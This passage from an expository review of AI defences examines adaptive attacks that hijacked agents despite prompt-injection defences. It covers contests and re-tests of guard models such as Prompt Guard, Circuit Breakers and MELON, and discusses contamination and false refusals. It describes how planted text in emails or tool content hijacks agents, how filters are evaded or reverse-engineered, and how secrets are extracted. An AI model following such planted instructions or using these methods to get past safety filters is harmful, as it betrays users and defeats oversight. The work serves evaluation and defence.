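MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo. Nasr and colleagues used different tests for the other four defences, mostly the ones their developers had used. On HarmBench, a set of requests for harmful content, adaptive attacks succeeded on 98% of requests against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. The attack on StruQ succeeded every time. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but Nasr and colleagues got past it every time, and the hijacked model did the attacker's task about as accurately as an undefended one. The developers of most of the twelve defences had originally reported attack success rates close to zero.

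GPT-5 Mini is the clearest example of why the fixed attack was a poor test. The attack never succeeded on this model, with any of the defences or with none, so a developer who tried a new filter on GPT-5 Mini could have truthfully reported a 0% attack success rate even if the filter did nothing. The adaptive attack, however, hijacked the undefended model in 75% of scenarios.

Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these figures. The benchmarks differ, and so do the attacks, which the testers chose separately for each defence. PIGuard's 71% is the lowest rate against Gemini, but it is hard to interpret because PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep their small advantage if someone adjusted them to block no more than an acceptable amount of harmless text.

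The selection also left out a whole type of defence. Some designs make the agent settle its plan before it reads anything untrusted, so planted text cannot add new actions. Nasr and colleagues skipped three of these, including one called CaMeL, saying the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. They add that such designs suit only some tasks and make an agent noticeably less useful. Five of the paper's fourteen authors had helped design CaMeL. Their reason for skipping it is technical and seems sound, but the omission means the paper does not show that all defences fail. Its results cover only defences that let the model read hostile text and try to make it react well.

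In the training family of defences, as earlier with image classifiers, training on a fixed collection of attacks did not protect a model against new ones. Nasr and colleagues say that, for images, training gave meaningful protection only when software kept devising new attacks as the training proceeded. Even then, it worked only against the kinds of attack included in the process.

### How much the attackers gained from disclosure

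The re-test of MELON provides a rare measurement of how much a published design helps an attacker. On agents running Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded against MELON in 23% of scenarios. The automated search succeeded in 76% when the testers gave it no information about how MELON works, and in 95% when they gave it the MELON paper and code. The search therefore raised the success rate by 53 percentage points, and access to the design raised it by a further 19. These results cover one defence on one model, and the design might help more if an attacker could make only a few attempts. Still, most of the increase would have occurred even if MELON's developers had never published it.

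The attack on MELON also suggests that hiding a prompt may not protect a filter the way a secret key protects a cipher. The attack used planted text that worked on the real run but did not affect the second run, so guessing the hidden request was unnecessary.

Nasr and colleagues published examples of successful attacks on several of the defences, including filters that companies offer for practical use. They acknowledge that attackers could misuse their methods, but think keeping quiet would be more dangerous because people would keep deploying defences that only appear to work. This argument is strong for the research prototypes, which few people rely on, but weaker for filters already in use, unless their owners can act on the warning. The paper describes no fixes, and a quick fix is unlikely if the faults come from how these classifiers learn. An operator who reads the paper can at least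 stop relying on the filter for anything important, for example by requiring a person to approve payments.

### The human contest

Nasr and colleagues also opened some of the defences to the public, in an online contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge used one AgentDojo task, and contestants had to plant text that hijacked the agent. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked, but nobody told them which model they faced or whether a defence was present. For each defence, one challenge used it and a matching one did not.

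Contestants beat every challenge. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. The researchers could compare contestants with the automated search in 29 scenarios. At least one contestant succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. Only three contestants attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

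The gap between 75% and 100% is a reason to invite many people, since no single tester found everything the crowd found. But the crowd also had more chances than the search, which ran once, while up to several hundred people worked independently on each scenario. Nasr and colleagues think the search would have done much better with several fresh starts.

The contest also produced success rates by attempt, but these depend on what contestants were trying to do. On five of six models, attempts succeeded more often with PromptGuard in place than without it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash the rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. The filter probably did not make attacks easier. Prizes went to the shortest successful text, so a contestant who had found one that worked had reason to submit many trimmed versions of it, and each success raised the rate.

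### Eight defences for agents

A few months before *The Attacker Moves Second*, a separate group, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), reached a similar result on a smaller scale. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* reports their tests of eight defences against prompt injection. Three were meant to detect planted instructions, four changed what the model reads, and one retrained the model. Of the 100 test cases, half were attempts to make the agent do direct harm, such as an unauthorised payment, and half were attempts to steal data. The researchers assumed white-box access to both the agent and its defence, and measured the share of cases in which the attack succeeded.

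Each of the eight defences failed against adaptive attacks in more than half the cases. The agents ran on two small open models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B. On Vicuna 7B, the benchmark's original attacks succeeded in 56% of cases with no defence, and the best defence cut this to 12%. On Llama 3 8B, where the testers could apply only six of the defences, the original attacks succeeded in 9% of cases with no defence. The adaptive attacks succeeded more often against defended agents than the original attacks did against undefended ones. Because the two kinds of attack differed greatly in strength, this comparison does not show that the defences made the agents weaker.

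One of the three detectors was the Protect AI filter that Nasr and colleagues later tested. It flagged 61% of the original attacks, but 1% of the adaptive attacks on one agent and 10% on the other. Two teams using different methods, models and benchmarks found the same filter easy to get past, which is better evidence than either result alone. Both teams could test the filter because Protect AI had put it online. Zhan and colleagues also published their own code. They did not measure how the defences affected ordinary use, and they caution that their figures cannot show which defence is best.

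### The dispute over Circuit Breakers

Outside researchers have tested Circuit Breakers more than any other of the twelve defences. Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced it in the 2024 paper *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* as an alternative to teaching a model to refuse. The training changes the model's internal activity so that a harmful answer breaks down as the model begins to produce it. They claimed that it protects models from "strong, unseen adversarial attacks" without making them less capable.

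The company Gray Swan published the code and the trained models, and a critical review, *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, followed within days. The reviewers welcomed the general approach but questioned both halves of the claim. They found that with the defence, the model refused 38.5% of a large collection of harmless prompts that sound risky, up from 4% without it. They also reported a "moderate" vulnerability to a variant of a standard attack.

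Readers of the review disputed both findings. One asked why the defended model refused so many of these prompts when it refused much less than one of Anthropic's commercial models on a collection of real conversations. Defenders of a method can reasonably prefer the real conversations as a test, because most users do not ask questions that sound like crimes. A commenter on *breaking circuit breakers* objected that little could be concluded from the attack experiment. One of the reviewers replied that a working variation had been very easy to find, since the fourth one tried had succeeded. The developers, who could have said whether 38.5% matched their own measurements, do not seem to have joined the discussion.

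Later tests gave very different answers about how well Circuit Breakers holds:

- *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) used the released training scripts to rebuild the defence on an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat. Its attack failed on the first 100 requests, and on a larger set it succeeded on 10 of 520.
- *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports a success rate of 25%, compared with 2.5% for an earlier standard attack that had white-box access.
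- Nasr and colleagues, with an attack adapted to the defence, succeeded on every HarmBench request.

The tests used different models and requests, so the figures do not trace a steady decline. The low figures were accurate reports of what particular attacks could do, but they misled readers who took them as a measure of the defence itself. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) showed another way such figures can mislead. Automated tests at the time mostly sent a single message. The researchers instead hired people to attack published defences over a whole conversation, had reviewers check each success, and released the resulting jailbreaks.

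These tests were possible only because the scripts and trained models were public. The scripts let researchers rebuild the defence on another model, and the reviewers could measure the trained models in the first week. A company that had kept the method private could have continued to quote its own results.

### Whether a breakable defence still raises costs

A success rate of 100% does not measure how long the attack took. Someone could defend Circuit Breakers, or any of the others, for making attackers work harder even if they eventually succeed. If a defence makes each success take four times as long, some attackers will give up or choose another target. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, calling filters a useful but limited component that can stop unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

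Their own figures give a rough estimate of how much work the defences add for an attacker. The automated search needed a median of 13 attempts to hijack an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. These medians cover only the scenarios in which the search succeeded, so they understate the difficulty. All three are small numbers for a program that can send thousands of messages.

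MELON sometimes had a larger effect against human attackers. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, contestants succeeded in 11.1% of attempts without MELON and 0.4% with it. If an operator closed an account after ten attempts, and each attempt independently had the average chance of success, an attacker's chance of succeeding before losing the account would be 69% without MELON (1 − (1 − 0.111)^10) and 4% with it (1 − (1 − 0.004)^10). A breakable defence is well worth having in that situation. On one version of GPT-5, however, the success rate was 1.9% without MELON and 2.4% with it, so MELON would not have helped.

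The calculation holds only if the operator notices failed attacks. In a prompt injection, the attacker can test attacks on their own copy of the agent, and of the filter if it can be downloaded, then send the victim only the text that worked. Attackers can also share a successful attack, so one person does the work and many benefit. Nasr and colleagues set costs aside because they wanted to know whether a defence works at all. They argue that a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of rented processors should not count as secure in the way that a cipher does.

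The argument that a defence is useful because it makes attacks take more effort therefore applies best to a filter that a company runs on its own servers and watches closely, and least to the defences that are easiest to re-test. It also replaces the original papers' claim of near-zero attack success rates with a more modest one, that the defence will slow down casual attackers.

### What a fair comparison requires

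These disputes suggest that two testers' results can be compared only if they used the same task, underlying model, attacker access and effort. The model can matter more than the defence. In the table above, an undefended agent on GPT-5 Mini resisted the adaptive attack better than a Gemini agent did with any of the defences except PIGuard. Attacker access also matters, as MELON's 76% and 95% show.

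Running an identical attack on every defence favours any whose developers prepared for that attack, and favours even more any whose training data included it. Such contamination of training data also affects benchmarks for filters. The image researchers instead varied the attack and held the attacker's access and resources constant. This makes results harder to compare, because part of the difference between two defences may come from how good an attack the tester devised for each. Contests in which teams submit defences can reduce the problem by having the same crowd attack each one.

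Testers should also compare false refusal rates, though the reliability of these rates depends on the harmless examples used to measure them, as the argument over Circuit Breakers shows. Reporting results for ordinary conversations as well as for harmless prompts chosen to sound alarming helps.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), which proposes an audit to run before anyone relies on a published defence, adds two requirements. Testers should report cases where a defence makes attacks more successful, since every defence in its single-message tests did so in at least one case, and the largest effect in the whole study was an increase in attack success. They should also try at least one kind of attack that unfolds over several messages, because single-message results did not predict results from longer conversations for any of the six models tested.

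The defence's developers should have a chance to check the re-test. A tester who rebuilds a defence from a description may get a setting wrong and break something weaker than the original. Carlini and colleagues warn of this risk in their own large collection of defences, and they thank the developers who helped get the code running properly. Such help is more useful before publication than a rebuttal afterwards. Nasr and colleagues ask developers to make re-testing easy by releasing their code and providing a simple way to try attacks by hand. They also recommend that developers attack their own defence first, since nobody is better placed to know its weak points.

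### Re-testing by machine

Releasing a defence's code does not guarantee that other researchers can run it and check the defence. To build their benchmark, Carlini and colleagues narrowed about 612,000 research papers down to 211 that described distinct defences for image classifiers and came with code. After a few hours' work on each, they could run only 46 of the defences. Most of the rest depended on outdated software or lacked instructions. They stress that these failures do not make the papers wrong.

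The 46 papers yielded 51 working versions of defences. Carlini and colleagues added 24 published defences that teachers had rewritten to be short and clear for a student course. They asked AI agents to break all 75 without human help, counting a defence as broken if the attack at least halved the classifier's normal accuracy. An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 teaching versions. It also broke 9 of the 51 versions from research code according to the paper's chart, or 6 according to its text. An agent running on the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the research versions but only 13 of the teaching versions.

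Much of the difference arose because the research code was untidy. None of the agents could break any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a software library, because they kept calling functions that this version does not have. Bad code therefore gave these defences some accidental protection, but a patient person could get round it, and it hindered honest testers just as much. Giving an agent the paper as well as the code did not help. Tramèr and colleagues had already argued in 2020 that human testers, too, learn more from a defence's code than from its developers' description.

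The agents cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. They ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, so the counts probably understate what current models can do. *Claudini* (2026) argues that AI agents can now improve attacks largely by themselves, so developers should not call a defence robust until it has withstood at least that much automated effort.

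## Safety filters released with open weights

Carlini and colleagues could run fewer than a quarter of the research defences they collected. Guard models are much easier to re-test because their developers package them for others to download and use. Outsiders have compared dozens of them. Repairing a guard model after people have downloaded it is harder.

### How a filter reaches a decision

A guard model gives each text a score, and the software around it compares the score with a threshold. HiveTraceGuard-Pro, a small guard model for Russian and English, is a simple case. As Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, describe it, the model reads a safety policy and a conversation, then produces one word, "safe" or "unsafe". Like any language model, it chooses by giving each candidate word a number. If *u* is the number for "unsafe" and *s* the number for "safe", the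 score is

e^*u* / (e^*u* + e^*s*),

which always lies between 0 and 1. When *u* is 2 and *s* is 1, the score is 0.73. With a threshold of 0.5 the verdict is "unsafe", and with a threshold of 0.8 it would be "safe".

Meta's Prompt Guard, a small classifier that looks for jailbreaks and prompt injections, outputs a score for each text. In the examples in Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a harmless text scores 0.001 and a malicious one scores 1.000. Whether a text that scores between these extremes is blocked depends on the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Anyone who has the weights can see every score and choose a threshold that suits their users.

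Comparisons of filters need to report both missed attacks and wrongly blocked requests, because attacks are rare in ordinary use. If 100 of 1,000,000 requests are malicious, a filter that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests will stop 95 attacks and 9,999 harmless requests. Fewer than one in a hundred of the requests it blocks is an attack. A second filter that catches only 80% of attacks but wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests would stop 80 attacks and about 1,000 harmless requests. Many operators would prefer the second filter, even though it would rank below the first on attacks caught.

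This problem is hard to see in test sets because such a large share of the requests in them are attacks. In a test set of 100 attacks and 100 harmless requests, the first filter would be right 97% of the time, and 95 of the 96 requests it blocked would be attacks.

### What the developers released

All the developers in the table published weights and some test results. They differ mainly in what they did with their training data.

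| Filter | Training data | Terms for the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard (Meta) | Private | Meta's own Llama licence |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | Private | Llama licence, after filling in a form |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | Private | Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | Private | Apache 2.0 |
| WildGuard (Ai2, a non-profit institute) | Public, after accepting terms of responsible use | Apache 2.0 |
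| HiveTraceGuard-Pro (HiveTraceLab) | Private, but described in detail | Apache 2.0 |

Meta says it offers Prompt Guard 2 as an open-source tool to help developers reduce the risk of prompt attacks, but its licence is more restrictive than "open-source" usually implies. According to *Prompt-Guard-86M*, Meta's download page for the first version, users must avoid a list of prohibited uses, and companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission. The download form has fields for name, date of birth, country, employer and job title.

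OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard differs from the others because the operator writes the safety policy and the model reads it along with each text. OpenAI presented this as a way for developers to apply their own rules without training a new filter. The operator can keep the policy private and change it quickly, so the policy is the closest equivalent in a filter to the secret key in Kerckhoffs's principle. The comparison holds only partly, because an attack that confuses the model under any policy would still work after the change.

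WildGuard is the most open of the six because Ai2 also released its code and its training and test examples. Outsiders can examine the labels as well as the finished filter. Oblakov and colleagues cite agreement scores of 0.55 to 0.72 among WildGuard's human labellers, where 1 is perfect agreement. People often disagree about what counts as harmful, so no filter trained on their judgements could satisfy everyone. HiveTraceLab has not finished checking the licences of all its training data sources, which would make publishing that data legally awkward.

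### Ten filters and 145 new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten downloadable filters on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. About 1,300 came from public collections, including jailbreaks used in 2022 and 2023, the JailbreakBench benchmark, and harmless conversations. Young wrote the other 145 for the study. The sources listed in the paper add up to 1,545, because the harmless prompts exceed the stated total by 100. Each filter received each prompt once, as a single message.

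Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B did best, agreeing with Young's labels on 85.3% of the prompts. It blocked 82.0% of the harmful ones and passed 91.2% of the harmless ones. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B passed 97.3% of the harmless prompts but blocked only 21.8% of the harmful ones. A version of LlamaGuard made by volunteers scored lowest, at 38.0%, while a filter that passed everything would have scored 35%.

The paper's main finding is that Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91.0% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young calls this difference of 57.2 percentage points a generalisation gap and recommends judging filters by it instead of by overall accuracy.

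But the gap between a filter's scores on the two sets is a poor measure, because the sets contain very different shares of harmless prompts: about 500 of 1,300 in the public set and 10 of 145 in the new one. A filter that passed everything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a gap of 31 or 32 points, without having learned anything. Young's totals can be used to estimate how many harmful prompts each filter blocked in each set, assuming it judged the ten harmless new prompts as accurately as the harmless public ones.

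| Filter | Correct on public prompts | Correct on new prompts | Harmful public prompts blocked (estimate) | Harmful new prompts blocked (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B (IBM) | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B (IBM) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
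| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B's apparent 26-point fall almost disappears. It was about equally bad at catching harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard's fall remains, so the mix of prompts does not explain it.

Young's labels may explain part of it. One of the new prompts asks which household chemicals people should never mix, and Young counts it as an error if a filter lets that prompt through. Another asks for a late refund because of a death in the family. Young reports that the people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely, but Alibaba and Meta may not have built their filters to block such questions, so a filter can lose marks for following a different policy.

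Two of the filters sometimes answered the prompt or played along with it instead of judging it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. Young considers this worse than an ordinary miss because the filter itself can write the harmful text. The danger depends on the surrounding software. A program that looks only for a verdict would never show that text to a user, though it would still need a rule for handling responses without one.

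Before publishing, Young notified organisations that use the filters. Young withheld the detailed templates behind the new prompts, though the paper includes some examples. The paper does not report any repairs to the filters. Young left out commercial filters from OpenAI and Anthropic because their terms of service restrict this kind of testing, so only developers who had released their weights risked an embarrassing result.

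### Whether contamination explains the fall

If a filter's training data includes the test prompts, a high score may show only that it has memorised them. The old jailbreaks in Young's test had circulated for years, so any developer could have trained on them. Contamination would explain a large fall in score on new prompts, but so would other causes. The filter may have learned the style of well-known attacks without having seen these ones, or the new prompts may be harder. Young concedes that the study cannot distinguish between these explanations, and that 145 prompts, written by the person running the test, are a small and possibly biased sample.

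Searching the training data for the test prompts is the most direct way to check whether a filter was trained on them. Anyone can do this for WildGuard, whose estimated detection rate fell from 84% to 38%, because Ai2 published the data. Only Alibaba can do it for Qwen3Guard. The study did not include such a search.

Publishing training data can also contaminate the evaluation of later filters. HiveTraceLab trained HiveTraceGuard-Pro on WildGuard's public data, and Oblakov and colleagues accept that WildGuard's test set is therefore no longer an independent check on their model. Some documentation now includes a warning about this. For example, Mozilla.ai's page on Meta's filter, *Prompt Guard*, has columns for the threshold and for contamination beside its benchmark results.

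### A comparison run by a contestant

Oblakov and colleagues searched their training data for items from nearly every test they used. They counted a test item as contaminated if it appeared word for word in the training data or shared most of its short word sequences with a training text. The overlap was at least 27.1% for a Russian set of prompt injections, 21.3% for the prompts in the public English benchmark Aegis-2.0, and 10.0% for a public set of attacks.

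They then removed the overlapping items and scored their filter again. Removing the exact matches left its score on Aegis-2.0 almost unchanged, at 0.823 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines both kinds of error. On the set of attacks, the share it caught fell from 80.6% to 78.4%. Contamination on this scale therefore does not always inflate a score by much, which is a reason to doubt that it explains all of Qwen3Guard's fall. But the paper acknowledges that the search can miss translated items, because it compares words within one language. It found an overlap of only 0.07%, even though the English prompt injections are translations of the Russian ones.

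The main comparison covers 35 filters on 19 groups of tests, with a closer look at 15 of the filters. HiveTraceLab's filter, HiveTraceGuard-Pro, came third overall, but fifth when the comparison excluded three groups of tests that HiveTraceLab had assembled and used during development. Among the 15 filters examined more closely, it ranked first on HiveTraceLab's Russian requests and eleventh on the Aegis-2.0 prompts.

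The paper appears honest about these problems, since it marks the contaminated results and reports a test that went badly. HiveTraceLab had set aside 156 Russian dialogues and used them only once, after the filter was finished. The filter missed 9% of the attacks but flagged 40 of 71 safe replies, a false refusal rate of 56%. On the two sets of replies used during development, the rates had been 4% and 19%. Oblakov and colleagues suspect that the safe replies, all continuations of role-play, were unlike the filter's training data. A filter can therefore do much worse on unfamiliar text, either by missing attacks or by blocking harmless material.

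Nobody outside HiveTraceLab has reproduced the comparison. Anyone can download the filters and run them on the public tests, but HiveTraceLab keeps its own test sets and evaluation code private. HiveTraceLab also measured contamination only for HiveTraceGuard-Pro, so readers cannot correct the other filters' scores in the same way. HiveTraceLab and Young both found that Qwen3Guard-8B caught far more than LlamaGuard-3-8B. On HiveTraceLab's Russian requests, the largest of three Qwen3Guard models did best and the smallest did worst, which counts against Young's suggestion that smaller filters may cope better with new material.

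Neither study included adaptive attacks, to which, as the re-tests by Nasr and colleagues showed, filters are much more vulnerable.

### From report to repair

Meta's licence for the first Prompt Guard is dated 23 July 2024. Six days later the security company Robust Intelligence published *Bypassing Meta's LLaMA Classifier* (2024). The company had tested Prompt Guard on 450 malicious prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark, and it caught them all. After a simple alteration to the prompts, it caught one. Its researchers had found the weakness by studying the released weights, so in this case openness let outsiders expose a serious flaw within a week.

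It also left very little time for a repair. The researchers told Meta and opened a public report on GitHub, a code-sharing site and one of the places where Meta's terms ask people to report problems. The report included a short program that automated the attack. According to SC Media's *Meta's PromptGuard model bypassed by simple jailbreak, researchers say*, Meta had acknowledged the flaw by then but was still working on a fix, so attackers could use the flaw before Meta's users could protect themselves.

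Robust Intelligence later became part of Cisco, and in Cisco's *Bypassing Meta's LLaMA Classifier*, a more recent copy of the post, the researchers write that Meta fixed the problem. They do not describe the fix. At least two kinds of repair exist:

- Some software cleans up the text before Prompt Guard reads it. DragonHPC's *dragon.ai.inference.prompt_guard_utils.PromptGuard*, the documentation for an independent software library, describes a "hotfix" of this sort. It leaves the weights as they were.
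- Meta later trained a replacement, Prompt Guard 2. Meta's *PromptGuard 2* lists a fix for attacks of this general kind, which looks like a response to the 2024 report, although Meta does not make the connection there.

Neither repair automatically updates existing copies. Someone who downloaded the first version in July 2024 has to learn about the flaw, then add the cleaning step or switch to the new filter. Meta tells developers to switch, which requires accepting another licence, the Llama 4 licence named in Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*. Meta could warn the people who filled in the form on the original download page, but that list omits anyone who received the filter inside another product.

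Many people probably still use the first version. A copy of its download page from September 2026 shows 4,494,080 downloads over an unstated period and links to about thirty small applications that use the filter. The number of users is certainly lower, since automated systems often download the same file repeatedly, and some users may have added the cleaning step. The page was last changed in November 2025, but the name of one of its files includes a date from before the report, a hint that the weights are still the original ones. Microsoft's catalogue of AI models still offered the first version in June 2026, under the entry Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024), last updated in July 2024.

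SpecterOps' *Tokenization Confusion* (June 2025) reported that the replacement, Prompt Guard 2, also misjudged some malicious text. The security firm compared the filter to the programs that screen traffic to websites, and tried the same kinds of evasion that work on those programs.

A company that runs its own filter can update it much faster. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter at the Chinese company Sangfor. Semi-automatic software retrains the filter whenever staff confirm a new kind of attack or harmful request. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when people did it all. In two months, the software handled 14 of 15 new threats without people having to take over. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, so these figures need an outside check. The system also depends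 on watching customers' live traffic, which the developer of a downloaded filter never sees. The researchers released nine test sets so that others could measure the new threats, the reverse of Meta's choice of what to publish.

### Imitating a closed filter

Outsiders can learn how a filter behaves even when its weights are private. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) report that they queried ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 and built imitations of the systems' safety rules that matched more than 92% of the time, for less than $85 in fees.

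An attacker can practise unseen on a good imitation of a secret filter, which weakens the case for secrecy. But the imitation may be wrong about the texts the attacker cares about, and it goes out of date when the company changes the filter. Secrecy therefore gives more protection to a filter that its owner replaces often, as Sangfor says it does, than to one that stays the same for a year.

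## Contests in which defences are submitted to be attacked

Young chose which guard models to test, and Robust Intelligence tested Meta's filter on its own initiative. In a contest, an organiser provides the targets and sets the rules, and many people attack at once. Cryptographers were already debating in the 1990s what such contests can show.

### Two precedents from cryptography

From 1997 to 2000, the US standards agency NIST ran a competition to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a new cipher. Fifteen designs became candidates, and the teams behind them attacked one another's published ciphers. These teams had the skill to find flaws and a strong motive to expose them in a rival's work. The winner, a Belgian design called Rijndael, had therefore withstood years of study by people who knew its full design and lacked only the key.

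While that competition was under way, Schneier (1998), a member of one of the teams, criticised a different kind of contest in *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*. In these contests, companies offer a large sum to anyone who breaks their product, then call the product secure when nobody collects. He gave three reasons why an unclaimed prize proves little.

First, the rules are usually unfair. Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows the design, but many contest organisers provide an encrypted file without explaining the cipher, and accept only one kind of success. The designers of the FEAL cipher ran such a contest in the mid-1980s. Nobody won, but cryptographers have since broken FEAL repeatedly.

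Nobody controls how attackers analyse a submitted defence. If ten people each spend 100 hours on it, the organiser cannot tell whether they did 1,000 hours of distinct work or repeated the same 100 hours of work ten times. They may also lack the skill to analyse it well.

Finally, prizes rarely attract the best people. Schneier considered $125 an hour a conservative rate for a competent codebreaker. At that rate, a $10,000 prize pays for two weeks' work, and only if the codebreaker wins. Experts are better off taking paid work or studying something they can publish.

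Schneier allowed a few exceptions, including RSA's factoring challenges and the AES competition. His own team offered $10,000 for the best criticism of Twofish, its AES candidate. The design was public, and any kind of result could win. He thought people should trust a cipher according to how much analysis it has had, whether or not there was a contest.

Schneier's argument applies to targets that survive. A successful attack is informative whoever finds it, provided it works on a faithful copy of the defence. Most targets in AI contests have been broken, so organisers have rarely been able to cite an unclaimed prize as evidence of security. They instead use the results to rank defences, and a ranking depends on the rules, who took part and how hard they tried, all of which Schneier distrusted.

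### Teams that defend and attack

The closest AI counterpart to the AES competition took place in 2024 at SaTML, an academic conference on secure machine learning. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes how each defending team had to protect a secret of six random letters and digits. The organisers placed the secret in the instructions of a chatbot running on GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 70B, and attackers tried to get it out by chatting.

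A defence could have three parts: extra instructions for the chatbot, a program that edited its replies, and a prompt telling a language model how to edit them. Each part could be no longer than 512 characters.

Each defence also had to leave the chatbot useful. The organisers tested the defended chatbots on questions from two general benchmarks, read the defences and held trial conversations. They ruled out tricks such as giving very short answers or going silent after a certain number of messages. They set the pass mark low and said that any defence that didn't affect normal conversation should pass easily. Thirty-nine teams submitted 72 defences, but only 44 qualified.

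Nobody told the attackers how the defences worked. They could first practise on copies containing random secrets, with no limit except the server's speed. They then attacked a scored copy with a fixed secret, and had ten guesses at it. A team that guessed correctly earned 1,050 points, minus 50 for each scored chat it had opened, plus a bonus of up to 200 for being early. The organisers multiplied this by 0.85 for every team that broke the defence. If two teams broke a defence, and the first of them used three chats, its score was

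(1,050 − 150 + 200) × 0.85² ≈ 795.

The multiplier rewarded attackers for going after defences that others could not break, which partly addresses Schneier's worry that contestants all try the same things. The best defence was the one the fewest teams broke.

In 137,063 chats, 35 of the 65 attacking teams extracted at least one secret, and each of the 44 defences was broken at least once. The three winning defences all gave the chatbot false secrets to reveal in place of the real one, and used a program to check replies for the real secret, including some common disguised forms of it. Two of them also changed the capital letters in replies, so that a leaked secret would be incomplete.

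Six of the seven best defences ran on Llama 2, although GPT-3.5 was better at following the defenders' instructions. One winning team suggested that this ability also helped attackers. GPT-3.5 was harder to talk into revealing the secret, but an attacker who succeeded could give it complicated directions for getting the secret past the filters.

A decoy works best while the attacker does not know it is there, so the winning defences relied on the kind of secrecy that Kerckhoffs warned against. The most successful attackers worked out the designs by chatting with the chatbots. Some filters let attackers check a guess without using up a scored attempt, because a chatbot might react differently when a reply contained the true secret. Two of the three teams that won prizes for defence also won prizes for attack.

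Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that if filters cannot protect one short string, they will do worse with vaguer material, such as misinformation. This seems right for filters alone. But a sensible company would keep the secret out of the chatbot's instructions, which the contest's rules prohibited. It could also repair its filter after the first leak, while the defending teams had to leave theirs unchanged once the attacks began.

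### Microsoft's email contest

Several of the same organisers later ran LLMail-Inject, a contest led by Microsoft, from December 2024 to February 2025. This time they supplied the defences, and contestants only attacked. *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024), from Microsoft's security response centre (MSRC), describes a simulated email assistant. A user asks it to summarise recent messages, one of which the contestant has sent. The contestant wins if the assistant takes an action the user never requested, such as sending an email.

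The organisers tested four defences separately, then all four together:

- Spotlighting is the prompt-based defence that Nasr and colleagues later broke.
- Prompt Shields is a trained classifier that Microsoft also sells.
- A language model acts as a judge and looks for attacks.
- TaskTracker compares the assistant's internal activity before and after it reads the emails, to detect a change of task.

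Combining these five arrangements with two models and several scenarios gave 40 levels. Defences can be compared fairly only between levels with the same model and scenario, because some scenarios were harder than others regardless of the defence. In some, for example, the attacker had to write an email that the assistant would retrieve from a crowded inbox. On the combined levels, a single email had to get past all four defences.

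LLMail-Inject meets Schneier's test of fairness better than the SaTML contest did because contestants knew which defence they faced, although Prompt Shields remained a black box. However, the winner complained of being unable to read the assistant's replies, which a real attacker would see by practising on an account of their own.

According to MSRC's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025), the two best teams each solved 36 of the 40 levels and the next two solved 35. The defences still slowed most contestants. The original deadline was 20 January, and the rules allowed an extension if fewer than four teams had solved each of at least a tenth of the levels. The contest continued into February, which suggests that at least four levels had each been solved by no more than three teams.

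MSRC counted 370,724 submissions from 621 people. The published collection of attacks, *LLMail-Inject* (2025), contains 208,095 unique submissions from 839 participants. Removing duplicates would explain the smaller number of submissions, and the larger number of people suggests that the collection includes a second round.

That second round began on 13 March 2025, with $6,000 in prizes, and was Microsoft's first use of the attack data. The organisers built a blocklist meant to stop every successful attack from the first round and paraphrases of those attacks. They also cleaned the incoming text, upgraded Prompt Shields and TaskTracker, and rewrote the instructions to the judge and the assistant, then invited people to attack the result. Few developers have publicly tested a repair so soon after the original failure. But because the organisers changed so much at once, comparing the two rounds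 cannot show how much the blocklist contributed.

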